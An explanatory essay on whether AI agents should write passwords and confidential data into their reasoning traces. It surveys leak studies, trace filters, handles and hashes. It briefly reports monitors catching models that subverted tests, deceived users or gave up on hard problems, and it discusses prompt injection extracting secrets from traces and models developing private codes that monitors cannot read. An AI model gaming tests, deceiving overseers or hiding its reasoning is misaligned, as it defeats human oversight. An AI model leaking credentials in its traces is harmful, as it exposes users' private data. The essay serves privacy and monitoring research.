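# Should AI agents write out the credentials and confidential data they hold when they reason?

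## Agents, reasoning traces and the secrets they hold

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to run commands, read files and send requests. Many of those tools need a password or key, and the files often contain facts about people who don't know the agent exists. Most current agents write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers read this text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, to catch misbehaviour. If the trace repeats a password or a diagnosis, the overseers see it, and so can anyone else with access to the trace. This raises the question of how an agent should refer to the secrets it holds when it reasons.

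Suppose an online pharmacy has an agent deploy a new version of its website. The agent needs the password to the customer database, which is stored in a configuration file as DB_PASSWORD. The new checkout page then fails for some customers. The agent opens the server's log file to find out why and sees the order that triggered the error, including the customer's note to the pharmacist. She takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and wants to know whether the painkiller in her basket is safe with it. The agent now holds a credential it retrieved for the task and a confidential fact it came across by accident.

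### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. Software around the model assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final reply to the user or a request to call a tool, such as "print the last hundred lines of the log". If it requests a tool, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model may make hundreds of tool calls before it writes the final reply that ends the cycle.

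Codex sends the whole conversation with every query, and each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so once the log file is in the conversation, the model receives the warfarin note again at every later step. The context window limits the conversation's length. It is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can handle in one query, counting both what it reads and what it writes. When a conversation grows past a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

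Credentials are a routine part of this traffic. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for attaching tools to agents, which found that 88% required credentials. Credential values can also enter the context window by accident. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a case from an audit of agent logs in which a debugging command listed the running programs, including one with an API key in its command line, and the key became part of the transcript. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, add-on packages that extend what an agent can do. It traced 73.5% of the vulnerabilities it found to debug logging, which exposes credentials because agent frameworks feed whatever a program prints into the model's context.

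### The reasoning trace and its readers

The model reasons between reading and acting. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model restates the request, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. It may do this before its first action and again between tool calls. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models gives the length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. At the pharmacy, the model might reason that checkout fails on orders with long notes, that this note has 612 characters but the database column allows only 500, and that it should therefore widen the column, which requires logging in to the database. It could do this without repeating the password or the word "warfarin", but *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that traces often repeat such data.

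Several parties may read a reasoning trace. The company that developed the model may run a monitor, a person or (more often) another model that checks traces and actions for misbehaviour. The operator, the business that deploys the agent, may want the trace for debugging, and the user who set the task may watch it on screen. How much the operator and user see depends on the model. Anthropic never returns the raw trace. The operator gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that Anthropic's servers can decrypt at the next step. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace. An operator who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can read the full trace.

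It is easy to forget that the model provider, the company whose servers run the model, receives everything in the prompt. Xia and Park point out that providers may retain, log or cache transcripts even where they do not train on them, and they recall a fault in ChatGPT that showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Operators also have their own logging systems. *Soei* (2026) includes a search of the raw logs from 45 agent sessions, which found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of them. Of the 1,326 records containing such strings, 654 were the agents' own messages, 628 were commands they passed to tools, and 44 were typed by people. The logs came from a single developer, and the counts cover messages and commands, so they are weak evidence of how often hidden reasoning contains a key, but they give some idea of how readily an agent repeats one.

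Agents also read each other's text. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists messages between agents among the places where a copy of a secret can end up, along with conversation histories, memory stores, generated code and error reports. Reasoning can also pass between models. For example, OpenAI lets models in its GPT-5.6 family reuse one another's reasoning from earlier turns.

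A secret leaks when its value, meaning its actual content, appears where someone not entitled to it can read it. Whether a secret in a trace has leaked therefore depends on who can read the trace. The pharmacy's database administrator is entitled to know the database password, but the contractor who looks after the log archive probably isn't.

### Credentials and confidential facts

The agent has to handle the password and the customer's note differently. A credential is a string that grants access, such as a password, an API key or a session token, and the agent usually only has to pass it on intact. A confidential fact is information that bears on the task but that only some parties may learn, such as a diagnosis or the lowest price a seller will accept. The agent may have to think about it. Xia and Park make a related distinction between strings that grant permissions and details that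 identify a person, company or project, and they observe that a tool built to catch one can miss the other. For example, a scanner that looks for keys will miss the sensitive details in the file name layoff_bob.pdf.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, offer a definition that makes the contrast more exact. They call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls, with one final response, solves it whatever the stored data turn out to be. Write S(d) for the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data are d. The task is data-independent when

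S(d₁) ∩ S(d₂) ∩ S(d₃) ∩ … ≠ ∅,

where d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on run through all the data the agent might meet. If the intersection is empty, the task is data-dependent, and the agent has to look at the data, or have something else look, before it can choose what to do.

Logging in to the database is data-independent if we count "log in with whatever DB_PASSWORD holds" as the same call for every password. If the pharmacy also wants the agent to resubmit the orders that failed, that task is data-dependent, because no single sequence of actions is right for every order. An order whose note reads "leave it by the back door" can go straight through, but one with a question about warfarin should wait for the pharmacist, so someone or something must read the notes.

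Whether an agent needs to read a secret depends more on the task than on the type of secret. An agent that only has to widen a database column needs the length of the customer's note, but not its contents. An agent can usually pass on a password without reading it, but sometimes it has to inspect one. For example, an unescaped @ sign in a password will break a database address in URL form, and an agent looking for that fault has to know that the sign is there.

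### Private relative to a setting

It is fairly clear who may have the password, but harder to say who may have the note, because many people may properly read it. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed an approach to such cases that much of the research on agents has since adopted. On this view, information is private relative to the setting in which someone shared it, and each setting has its own norms about where the information may go next. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes, such as consent or confidentiality.

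When the customer tells the pharmacist in confidence that she takes warfarin, so that she can get safe medicine, the flow is proper. It becomes improper if the pharmacy sells the same information about her to an advertiser, because the sender, the recipient and the condition have all changed. Privacy in this sense allows a good deal of sharing, and Nissenbaum expressly rejects the idea that it means secrecy. Pharmacists, for example, need to know what their customers are taking in order to help them. The theory concerns personal information, so it does not strictly apply to a database password or a seller's lowest price, but we can still ask who may receive them and on what terms.

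For agents, *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) adds the requirement that a disclosure be necessary for the task as well as suitable for the recipient. For example, an agent should include a postal address in a delivery request but not in a question to product support. A fixed filter is poorly suited to such judgments because the same detail may be fine to tell a close friend but risky to tell a manager, and *Say Something Else* (2026) concludes that an agent has to reason about how much to share. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also takes this view, treating contextual integrity as a skill that models should learn to exercise in their chain of thought.

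An agent that reasons about whether it may mention the warfarin will probably write about the warfarin in its trace. If nobody else could read the trace, this would be a use of the information rather than a flow. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged adding a parameter for use, and she is increasingly persuaded. Once the trace has readers, the existing five parameters apply to it unchanged, and the monitor, the operator and the log archive each count as a recipient.

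### What a monitor does with the trace

Developers want to be able to read an agent's reasoning because it may reveal what the agent intends before it acts. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain that current models cannot carry out long chains of dependent steps internally and have to use the written trace as working memory. A harmful plan that takes much working out is therefore likely to show in the text, and misbehaving models have written things like "Let's hack". A monitor reads the trace together with the agent's actions and flags what looks suspicious. The developer's systems can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or pass the case on for closer review. Monitors described in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) caught models subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on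 hard problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. However, Korbak and colleagues stress that an innocent-looking trace is weak evidence of safety, because some reasoning is never written down. Monitorability is the term for how well a monitor can tell from the trace and the actions what an agent is doing and why.

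### Two ways to train a model

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example prompts paired with the responses they want, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. If the examples include written reasoning, the model learns to imitate that too.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The score may depend only on the outcome, in which case the trace can take whatever form helps the model succeed. The scoring procedure may also reward or penalise what the model writes in the trace.

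### Three answers

An agent that has a secret in its context window can do one of three things when it comes to write about it. It can write the value. It can write a handle, a label that picks out the secret without giving its value; Green and colleagues asked for something of this sort when they told models to replace personal data in their reasoning with placeholders. Or it can write nothing about the secret at all. For the pharmacy's agent, the traces might read like this:

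| What the agent writes | Logging in to the database | Dealing with the failed order |
|---|---|---|
| The value | "The password is plum-Tractor-58. I'll log in with that and widen the column." | "She takes warfarin and asks if the painkiller is safe. Hold this order for the pharmacist." |
| A handle | "I'll log in with DB_PASSWORD and widen the column." | "CUSTOMER_NOTE_1 has a question for the pharmacist. Hold this order." |
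| Nothing about the secret | "I'll widen the column." | "Hold this order." |

The agent does the same things in every row. A trace with the handle shows that the agent used the password without revealing it. If the trace doesn't mention the password at all, a reader has to work out from the commands whether the agent used it.

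## Why secrets appear in reasoning, and who can then read them

The case against letting an agent write out the values of its secrets is that models copy secrets into their reasoning traces, those traces reach people who aren't entitled to the secrets, and hiding the traces or filtering them afterward doesn't reliably stop this. On this argument, an agent should reason about its secrets without writing out their values, provided it has another way to refer to them whose drawbacks are smaller than the harm from the leaks.

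Researchers have tested the claim about copying much more thoroughly than the other claims, though mostly with personal data rather than passwords and keys. Whether the copies reach the wrong people depends a good deal on how the operator set up the agent.

### The founding study

For *Leaky Thoughts*, Green and colleagues tested 13 models with between 8 billion and more than 600 billion parameters. Eight were reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. The researchers generated profiles of 20 imaginary people, each with 26 items such as an age, a social security number and a list of current medications. The model acted as personal assistant to one of these people and had one of eight tasks, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment. The prompt then asked it to share one item from the profile. Using every combination of person, item and task gave 4,160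 prompts. Whether the model should share the item depends on the task, since a doctor may need the person's age but a restaurant usually doesn't.

Green and colleagues told the models not to reveal data the task didn't require, in either the reasoning trace or the answer. The models could refer to items in the trace by placeholders, such as the word "age" in angle brackets, but they hardly ever did. At least one placeholder appeared in 5.4% of the traces from DeepSeek-R1, and in between 0.2% and 1.1% of the traces from each of the other seven models. Private data appeared much more often, in 19% of the traces from s1-32B, 78% of those from s1.1-32B, and between 49% and 55% of those from each of the other six.

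The placeholder figures overstate how often the models disobeyed their instructions. The prompt allowed placeholders but didn't require them, and a model can work out that a restaurant doesn't need a customer's age without writing the age or a placeholder. At least 80% of the traces from s1-32B contained neither private data nor placeholders. The figures for private data are a better guide to how often the models disobeyed, although they too include prompts where the task required the item.

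To find out why the data appeared, the researchers sorted 100 leaking traces by hand. They classed 74.8% of the leaks as plain recollection, in which the model states a single item, such as "The user's age is 34." In another 16.5% the model recalled several items, and in 6.8% it called the user by name. They compared this to the difficulty of not thinking about a pink elephant when told not to.

Very little of this looks like reasoning that depends on the value. A model can tell that a restaurant doesn't need a customer's age without knowing that she is 34. But the labels describe only what the traces look like, and a model may still benefit from recalling an item. When Green and colleagues replaced the values in finished traces with placeholders, most of the models then gave less useful answers. Every prompt in the test also includes a request for an item by name, which encourages recollection,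 whereas an agent widening a database column hasn't been asked for the password.

Leaks in the answers had different causes. The most common, at 39.8%, was that the model misread what the task or setting called for. In 15.6% of cases, the model argued that the item was less sensitive than some other item. A better model might stop making these errors of judgment and still recite data in its trace, since a model can recite someone's age and then correctly decide to keep it private.

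The study has two main limits. All 13 models were open, partly because the companies behind many closed models don't release raw traces. Most of the analysis also used single questions rather than agents doing tasks. Green and colleagues ran a smaller test with agents on simulated shopping, Reddit and GitLab sites, and longer traces again tended to contain more private data.

### Longer traces

Green and colleagues also controlled how long the models reasoned. Using three of the models and 640 prompts, they cut each trace off at a fixed length, and if a model would have finished early, they inserted a phrase such as "But, wait," to keep it going. When they lengthened the traces from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of traces containing private data rose by 12.35 percentage points on average. Over the same range the answers became more private, by 9.85 points, so an operator who checked only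 the answers would conclude that longer reasoning had made the models safer. The answers also became less useful, since two of the three models withheld more of the items they should have shared. The models seem to have gone over the data again and become more cautious about sharing any of it, which put more of it in the trace and less in the answer.

Leaks may not increase as steadily with the length of the reasoning as this suggests. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with reasoning limits from 0 to 1,035 tokens. Four of them leaked more as soon as they could reason at all, then levelled off. Only OpenAI's o3 kept leaking more as the limit rose, from no leaks at 138 tokens to leaks in more than half of its replies at 1,035. The researchers attribute this to short limits cutting off its replies before it had finished. For most models, then, whether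 they write out their reasoning may matter more than how much of it they write.

### Newer and closed models

Reasoning models have improved a lot since 2025, so the early figures could be out of date. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) provides the best evidence that models still write out secrets when they reason. It tested eight open models with a reasoning mode. Each test put the model in charge of a service, such as a hospital's patient portal. The model's instructions contained the records of three invented people, one of them the logged-in user, and a rule that it must never pass on anyone else's data. The user then asked for another person's data, sometimes directly and sometimes by a trick, such as giving a wrong insurance number and asking the model to correct it. Each model received 630 such requests.

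| Model | Leaked in the answer | Leaked only in the trace | Leaked in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 87% |
| Apertus 70B | 51% | 20% | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75% | 13% | 89% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 3% |

The middle column ranges from 3% to 49%, but a low figure doesn't always mean that the model kept the data private. Apertus 8B leaked only in the trace in 7% of replies because most of the others also leaked the data in the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think almost never leaked data in its answers, but half of its replies exposed someone's record to anyone who could read the reasoning. Gemma 4 31B rarely leaked data in either place.

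Qwen3 8B shows most clearly that reasoning can reduce leaks in answers while increasing leaks overall. With reasoning off, it leaked in 55% of its answers. With reasoning on, that fell to 42%, but rose to 65% when leaks in the trace were also counted. In one example, Apertus 8B wrote another patient's insurance number in its trace, concluded that it must politely refuse to share it, and then refused.

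Otroshi Shahreza repeated the test on seven of the models with an explicit instruction to keep personal data out of their reasoning, and none of them leaked significantly less in the trace alone. Olmo 3 7B Think's rate rose slightly, from 13% to 17%. This instruction was a flat prohibition, unlike the placeholder instruction in the founding study, so the models' failure to follow it is harder to excuse.

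The models wrote out private data less often when the question had nothing to do with it. When asked about the deadline for a form, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated other people's records in 32% of replies, but the other six models in this test did so in 7% or fewer. When the question required the model to consult a record, as with "Was this person born before me?", the trace contained protected data that the one-word answer left out in 36% to 87% of cases. So most of these models seem to write out private data when they look it up, not simply because it is available.

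*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies secrets that no document states outright. In its main example, an agent preparing an expense report finds a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the lunch, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a search for "non-compete validity". None of these reveals much alone, but together they suggest that the user is looking for a new job. The researchers built 1,000 such tasks, each of which the agent could complete without stating the sensitive conclusion.

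They ran four models on these tasks with reasoning enabled. They counted a leak when a model stated or clearly implied a conclusion it had drawn, so the leaks in the traces are more than copied strings. The conclusion appeared in 82.4% of the traces and 81.4% of the answers. In 440 of the 4,000 pairs of trace and answer, or 11%, it appeared only in the trace. Without reasoning, the same models leaked it in 89.4% of their answers, so reasoning made leaks in the answers somewhat less common, as it did with Qwen3 8B. These rates don't measure how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Qiao and colleagues designed every task so that the tool results it required also contained the clues.

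Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the only closed model of the four, had the lowest leak rate in its traces, at 67.7%. The researchers could see only the reasoning text that Google exposed, so the true figure may be higher. They left OpenAI's GPT-5.4 out of this part of the study because they had no trace to examine.

Ahrend and colleagues got round this problem by asking models to include their reasoning in the reply. They gave each of six models a piece of personal data, told it not to repeat such data, and then asked for the item, either directly or with a request to explain its steps. Asking for the steps raised the average leak rate from 52.3% to 86.3%. The rate rose from 46% to 85% for Claude Opus and from 17% to 64% for o3. This shows that closed models will repeat data while explaining their steps, but an explanation requested by a user isn't the same as the model's hidden trace.

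Some evidence also suggests that instructions work better on stronger models. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) found that the most capable models tested responded best to prompts asking them to keep private data out of their reasoning, while weaker ones needed further training. If that holds generally, figures from small open models overstate the problem for the best agents, but this is hard to check without those agents' raw reasoning traces.

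None of these experiments measured how often models copy passwords or API keys, and the results may not apply to such credentials. A model deciding whether to disclose an age has to think about the age, but an agent logging in to a database has little reason to think about the password. Still, an agent that has to type the password into a command may well write it in the trace first. In the developer's logs searched for *Soei*, agents repeated strings that look like keys in both messages and commands.

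### What the trace adds

A copy of a secret in the trace matters only if it gives someone access that they didn't already have. At the pharmacy, the password is already in the conversation because the agent opened the configuration file to get it. Anyone who can read the whole conversation, including the model provider, can find it there. An operator who archives complete conversations would therefore gain little from keeping secrets out of the trace unless the files and tool results were also free of them, and Chen and colleagues found that many credentials enter through those files and results.

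The trace does widen access when its readers see less of the conversation than the model does. In the hospital portal, for example, a patient can't see the operator's instructions, which contain the other patients' records. But if the portal displays the model's reasoning, she can see whatever the model has copied from those instructions. Similarly, a trace can expose secrets to a monitor that receives only the trace and the actions, or to a second agent that receives the first one's reasoning but not its files. Kenney and colleagues contrast this with a conventional program, which confines a secret to a secrets manager and a few trusted processes.

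Reasoning can also end up in the answer by mistake. Green and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases that typically open a trace, such as "Okay," and "I need to", and found that some reasoning had spilled over in 5.55% of cases on average. The rate was highest for s1, at 26.4%. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder for the user's age and correctly refused to reveal the age, but then started reasoning again in the answer. There it stated that the user was 41 and added that a placeholder would be fine in the reasoning.

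Attackers can also use prompt injection, planting text in what a model reads so that the model follows their instructions. The trace adds to this risk only if an attacker can extract something from it that they could not get from the prompt. Green and colleagues compared what an attacker could extract from each. In 24.7% of cases on average, the attacker got at least one private item from the trace that they had not got from the prompt. This is the most direct measurement of the extra exposure that a trace creates, though the researchers used open models and did not try to defend them.

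A copy in the trace can also outlast the original. Otroshi Shahreza tested what happens when an operator removes a record from the instructions but leaves the earlier reasoning in the conversation, as some systems do. In each conversation, the model had written the record in its trace and withheld it from its first answer. The user then said that the model had already looked it up and asked what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think revealed part of the record in 8 of 57 such conversations, and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22. The other five models did so in 2 of 398 conversations combined. Even when a model didn't reveal the record, anyone who could read the reasoning could still see it there, so an operator who wants to delete a secret has to find every copy, including those in the model's own words.

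### Hiding the trace

An operator can prevent the most obvious kind of leak by hiding the trace, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do with their models' raw traces. If the hospital portal never displays the reasoning, the patient can't read other people's records in it. But hiding the trace wouldn't have helped in the conversation with DeepSeek-R1, where the model put its reasoning in the answer, and it doesn't affect what the provider's own staff and systems can read. Encryption isn't a dependable barrier either. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered 182 credentials from 315,320 blocks of encrypted reasoning that developers had published without knowing what was in them. Their result also shows that closed models write real credentials in their hidden reasoning.

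A company can't hide the reasoning trace from everyone, because monitors have to be able to read it. Once its monitors, its safety staff and perhaps an outside auditor have access, someone has to decide which of them may see confidential details such as a customer's medication. An operator who runs an open-weight model holds the full trace from the start, so it has to make the same decision for its own staff and logging systems.

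### Filtering the trace

A filter looks more promising, because it could remove the secrets and leave the rest of the reasoning for the monitor. Ahrend and colleagues compared five detectors that could handle the first step, finding the secrets. They tested each of six models 100 times on each of 11 types of personal data, from names and job titles to credit card and social security numbers. Of the 6,600 replies, all containing step-by-step reasoning, 5,697 leaked the item, and the detectors had to identify which ones.

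| Detector | How it works | Leaks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Look for telltale characters, such as the @ in an email address | 41% | Almost none |
| Word-based classifier | Learns from 2,220 texts with and without personal data | 32% | Few |
| GLiNER2 | A small model that picks out names, numbers and similar items | 56% or 97% | Very many for most models |
| o4-mini | A language model that judges whether the reply leaks | 49% | Few |
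| Claude Opus | A stronger language model doing the same job | 85% | Some |

The pattern rules caught every leaked email address, credit card number and MAC address (a code that identifies a network device), all of which have a distinctive format. They caught none of the names, sexes, job titles or employers, because they had no patterns for these. More worryingly, they caught only about half of the phone numbers and between 26% and 38% of the social security numbers, depending on the model. The rule for social security numbers looked for hyphens, so it presumably missed numbers written without them.

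Claude Opus had the best overall figure, but its performance varied widely with the model it was checking. It caught every leak from Mixtral and all but four of the 1,090 from Llama 3.3. With DeepSeek-R1, it missed all 100 leaked IP addresses, all 92 MAC addresses and all 50 social security numbers. It also missed all 24 social security numbers that o3 leaked. An operator who tested this filter only on Llama would not have discovered these failures before switching to DeepSeek-R1.

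Ahrend and colleagues give GLiNER2's average recall, the share of leaks it caught, as 56%. But their detailed results, which list the leaks caught and missed for each type of data, add up to 5,536 caught out of 5,697, or 97%. The detailed results are probably right, because they reproduce another score that the researchers report for this detector.

A detector that catches 97% of leaks sounds excellent, but it could achieve this by flagging nearly everything. The researchers don't list the false alarms, but we can work them out from a measure that they do give, the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms. If c is the number of leaks caught, m the number missed and f the number of false alarms, then

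F1 = 2c / (2c + m + f), so f = 2c / F1 − 2c − m.

DeepSeek-R1 leaked a social security number in 50 of its 100 replies. GLiNER2 flagged all 50, but its F1 score of 0.667 implies that it also flagged all 50 clean replies.

The same calculation for the other types of data shows that GLiNER2 flagged practically all of the 253 clean replies from DeepSeek-R1. It also flagged all 56 Qwen3 replies that didn't contain the credit card number. It did far better with o3, catching 95% of the leaks and flagging only about 45 of 399 clean replies. Some of o3's clean replies merely stated that it couldn't share its reasoning, which may have made them easy to recognise as clean.

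Ahrend and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was the hardest model for every detector. They suggest that its long reasoning puts personal data into transformed contexts where detectors overlook it. That may be why Claude Opus missed so much, although the study counted only data that reappeared word for word. It can't explain GLiNER2's poor score, which came from false alarms, since GLiNER2 caught 98% of DeepSeek-R1's leaks.

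The experiment didn't include passwords or keys. An operator can search the trace for the exact values of these, which it can't do for most personal data. The pharmacy knows that its database password is plum-Tractor-58, so a filter can look for that string even though its format doesn't mark it as a password. This should catch straightforward copies, but it will miss the password if the model splits it across two lines or describes it as a fruit, a farm vehicle and the number 58.

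Exact search is much less useful for confidential facts. Nobody at the pharmacy knew that a customer's note would mention warfarin until the agent opened the log file, so nobody could have put the word on a list. Even a listed fact can appear in other words. Otroshi Shahreza found that most of the models reasoned in English whatever language the records were in, and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records. A filter looking for the original wording would miss the translation. In the tasks that Qiao and colleagues designed, the sensitive conclusion doesn't exist until the model writes it down, so nobody can search for it beforehand.

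A language model could in principle catch paraphrases and inferences, but it has to read the secret to do so, which makes it one more recipient. If a different company runs the model, the operator is sending the customer's data to another business. The model may also repeat what it reads. While developing their judge, Ahrend and colleagues found that it tended to echo its instructions and write at length, which risked further leaks, so they restricted it to a fixed output format.

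In that format, the judge replaces a leaking reply with a notice that the response has been redacted. This is reasonable if the aim is only to protect the data, but a monitor would see the notice instead of the reasoning. At the pharmacy, the judge would remove the agent's whole explanation of why it widened the column and held the order because of one mention of warfarin. A filter that cut only the sensitive words would preserve more, but it would have to find exactly where they begin and end, which is harder than deciding whether a reply contains a leak.

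## Referring to a secret by handle instead of by value

If an agent refers to a password by a label such as DB_PASSWORD instead of writing its value, the trace contains no secret for a filter to find, and a monitor can still follow the reasoning. The label has to identify the secret without revealing any of it. "[REDACTED]" doesn't show which secret the agent means, and the last four digits of a number reveal part of it.

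### What counts as a handle

A handle is a label that picks out exactly one of the secrets in a task, stays the same for as long as the task lasts, and reveals nothing beyond what its readers may know. To put this more exactly, write h(s) for the label of a secret s. Then h(s) must differ from h(t) whenever s and t are different secrets, h(s) must be the same at every step, and every reader must satisfy

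P(X = x | h(s), K) = P(X = x | K),

where K is everything the reader is entitled to know and X is any fact the reader isn't entitled to know, including the value of s. The equation means that seeing the label doesn't help the reader guess the fact.

A secret here is defined by its role, such as "the password to the customer database", rather than by its string of characters. Labels based on roles are common. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to write placeholders such as API_KEY and CLIENT_NAME and to keep them consistent, even inside quotations. If the task involves a second client, CLIENT_NAME is no longer a handle because it could refer to either. *Turn* (Kizito, 2026) describes a programming language for agents that displays a credential only as the word "identity" and a name, such as "stripe" for the payment company. A developer with two Stripe keys would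 have to give them different names.

Some secrets, like the customer's note in the log file, have no name before the agent comes across them. Costa and colleagues name such items automatically by combining the name of the tool that returned them, a serial number and the field name. The subject line of an email might be named #read_emails_0.subject, so a reader can see where the text came from without seeing what it contains.

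A handle can become ambiguous when the secret's value changes. If the pharmacy's agent replaces an old database password, DB_PASSWORD means one string before the change and another after it. *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents*, a guide from AWS, addresses this with a label format that includes the secret's name, the field within it and, if necessary, the version. A reader of the trace can then see that the agent logged in with the current password after the previous one failed.

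If a label never changes, someone with access to many traces could use it to follow one person from task to task. According to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*, the European guidelines distinguish between pseudonyms that stay with a person everywhere, those that vary with the context, and those that change with every transaction. For a customer's data, a label that lasts for one task is usually enough. Xia and Park similarly generate their identifiers from a secret that changes with each session.

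The third requirement also covers the words in the label. A handle called HIV_TEST_RESULT hides the result but reveals that the person had the test. If readers aren't allowed to know that, the agent needs a neutral label such as RECORD_3 and a separate list where entitled readers can look up its meaning. Guidance from the EDPB (2025), the board of European data protection authorities, describes the same arrangement for personal data, with a lookup table or secret key to reconnect the data to the person.

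A neutral label can't hide what the surrounding sentences reveal. In *BodhiPromptShield*, Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) had software replace the sensitive passages in text for agents, and human annotators could still infer between 24% and 53% of the underlying facts. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person described as a student, whose studying can't be hidden while the word "student" remains in the text.

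### Redaction marks, false values and private codes

A redaction mark is the same for every secret, so a reader who sees "[REDACTED] failed, so I'll use [REDACTED]" can't tell whether the agent tried the same key twice or two different keys. Agents also work badly with redacted text. Xia and Park gave four models 200 short tasks and varied how the software disguised sensitive data before the models saw it. The models succeeded in 93.5% to 100% of tasks with nothing disguised, but each succeeded in only 2.5% with generic redaction.

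Giving each item its own placeholder, made up of a data type and a unique code, raised success only to between 20.5% and 38.5%. Xia and Park's own system, SlotGuard, reached 89.5% to 100% by also preserving the structure of what it replaced. For example, it turned /Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf into [REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf, so a model could still tell the folder and the file type. These figures probably overstate how much using handles in a trace would reduce success, because the models never saw the originals. An agent that has read the real path but avoids writing it still knows that the file is a PDF.

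SlotGuard replaces passwords and keys with made-up values in the same format, partly because a model may think the label API_KEY means somebody forgot to fill in the key. *SurrogateShield* (2026) argues similarly for replacing names and social security numbers with realistic false ones, which keep sentences natural. *CAMP* (2026) found that models replied coherently to such text as long as each false name stayed the same throughout, but it tested only four scenarios. False values are less suitable for a trace that people will read. A security engineer who finds a convincing key in the logs has to check whether it is harmless, and a monitor may mistake an invented diagnosis for a real one.

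A model might also use a private code, calling the database password "the garden one" because it contains the word "plum". This name could be unique and stable but still useless to everyone else, because there is no list where an authorized reader could look it up. The later discussion of monitorability covers whether training could lead models to develop such codes.

### Partial values and hashes

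Businesses often refer to a long number by its last four digits. We can work out how much this gives away by counting possibilities. If a value is equally likely to be any of N possibilities, it holds log₂ N bits of information, and each bit that someone learns halves the number of candidates. A nine-digit number, such as a US social security number, has at most a billion possible values, and its last four digits have 10,000:

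log₂ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 29.9 bits

log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits

Someone who learns the last four digits has 100,000 candidates left instead of a billion, so only 16.6 bits of the number remain secret.

The true figures for social security numbers are slightly lower. According to the Social Security Administration's *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?*, the agency doesn't use 102 of the possible values for the first three digits, 00 for the middle two, or 0000 for the last four. That leaves 898 × 99 × 9,999, or about 889 million numbers, which is 29.7 bits.

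Older Social Security numbers are easier to guess. The Social Security Administration explains that until June 2011, the first three digits reflected the state in a person's mailing address. If a state had 20 of these three-digit codes, someone who knew the state and the last four digits would have only 20 × 99 = 1,980 candidates to try.

The last four characters of a long random key are much less revealing. A key of 32 random digits and letters, upper and lower case, holds about 190 bits. Its last four characters disclose about 24 of them, and nobody can guess the rest. Those four characters would be a safe label, but a reader couldn't tell from them what the key was for.

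A hash can reveal a secret even though, unlike a partial value, it contains no recognisable piece of the original. A hash function turns any text into a string of random-looking characters, always the same string for the same text, and nobody knows a practical way to run a good one backward. But Ed Felten, then chief technologist at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, explained in *Does Hashing Make Data "Anonymous"?* (2012) that an attacker can instead hash every possible value and see which result matches.

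A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so hashing it gives practically no protection. Felten estimated that a laptop could hash all one billion possible social security numbers in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee, and in 2024 FTC staff said it would take seconds. A PIN requires 100,000 times fewer guesses. Even with a hash function that takes a full second per guess, an attacker could try every PIN in under three hours.

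An attacker could also quickly guess the pharmacy's database password, plum-Tractor-58. An attacker who assumes it is two words from a list of 10,000 followed by a two-digit number has 10,000 × 10,000 × 100 = 10 billion possibilities to try, only ten times as many as for a social security number.

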